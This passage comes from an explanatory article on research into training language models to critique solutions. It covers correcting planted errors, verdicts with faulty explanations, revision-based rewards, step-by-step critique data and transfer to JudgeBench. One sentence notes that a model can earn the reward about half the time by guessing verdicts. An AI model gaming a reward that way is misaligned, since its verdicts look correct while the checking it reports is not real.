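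The training also affected how models handled errors partway through a solution. The researchers had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked models to continue. The model trained to verify reached the right answer far more often than the one trained to answer, which did hardly any better than the original model. Fine-tuning on reasoning with corrections had a similar effect on Tsui's planted errors, but the model trained to verify had practiced only giving verdicts.

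### A correct verdict with a bad explanation

Rewarding a model for correct verdicts does not guarantee good critiques. If a model says 398 is the wrong answer to 17 × 24 because the right one is 418, its verdict is correct but its explanation is wrong, since the answer is 408. *RealCritic* (2025) criticizes earlier benchmarks for rating a critique as high quality whenever its verdict is right. The same problem affects training, because a model that guesses will earn the reward about half the time on data with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

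Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model use its critique to revise the answer, and increasing the reward if the revision was correct. This improved both the model's answers and its verdicts. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains a separate critic in two stages, likewise aiming for both accurate judgment and useful feedback.

Another approach is to give models better critiques to imitate. According to *DeepCritic* (2025), language models that check a solution step by step often write short comments that repeat the solution's reasoning without examining it. To create more careful examples, the researchers had Qwen2.5 72B Instruct critique each step, critique its own critique, and merge the two. They then used the merged critiques for supervised fine-tuning.

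Critique training can carry over to subjects outside the training data. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a critic only on programming tasks, then tested it on JudgeBench, which also covers general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. The critic scored 64.3%, comparable to the scores of stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the answers it judged came from GPT-4o, a more capable model than those whose answers it had trained on. The score measures how well the critic told good answers from bad ones, so it is unclear whether the ability to explain flaws carries over equally well.
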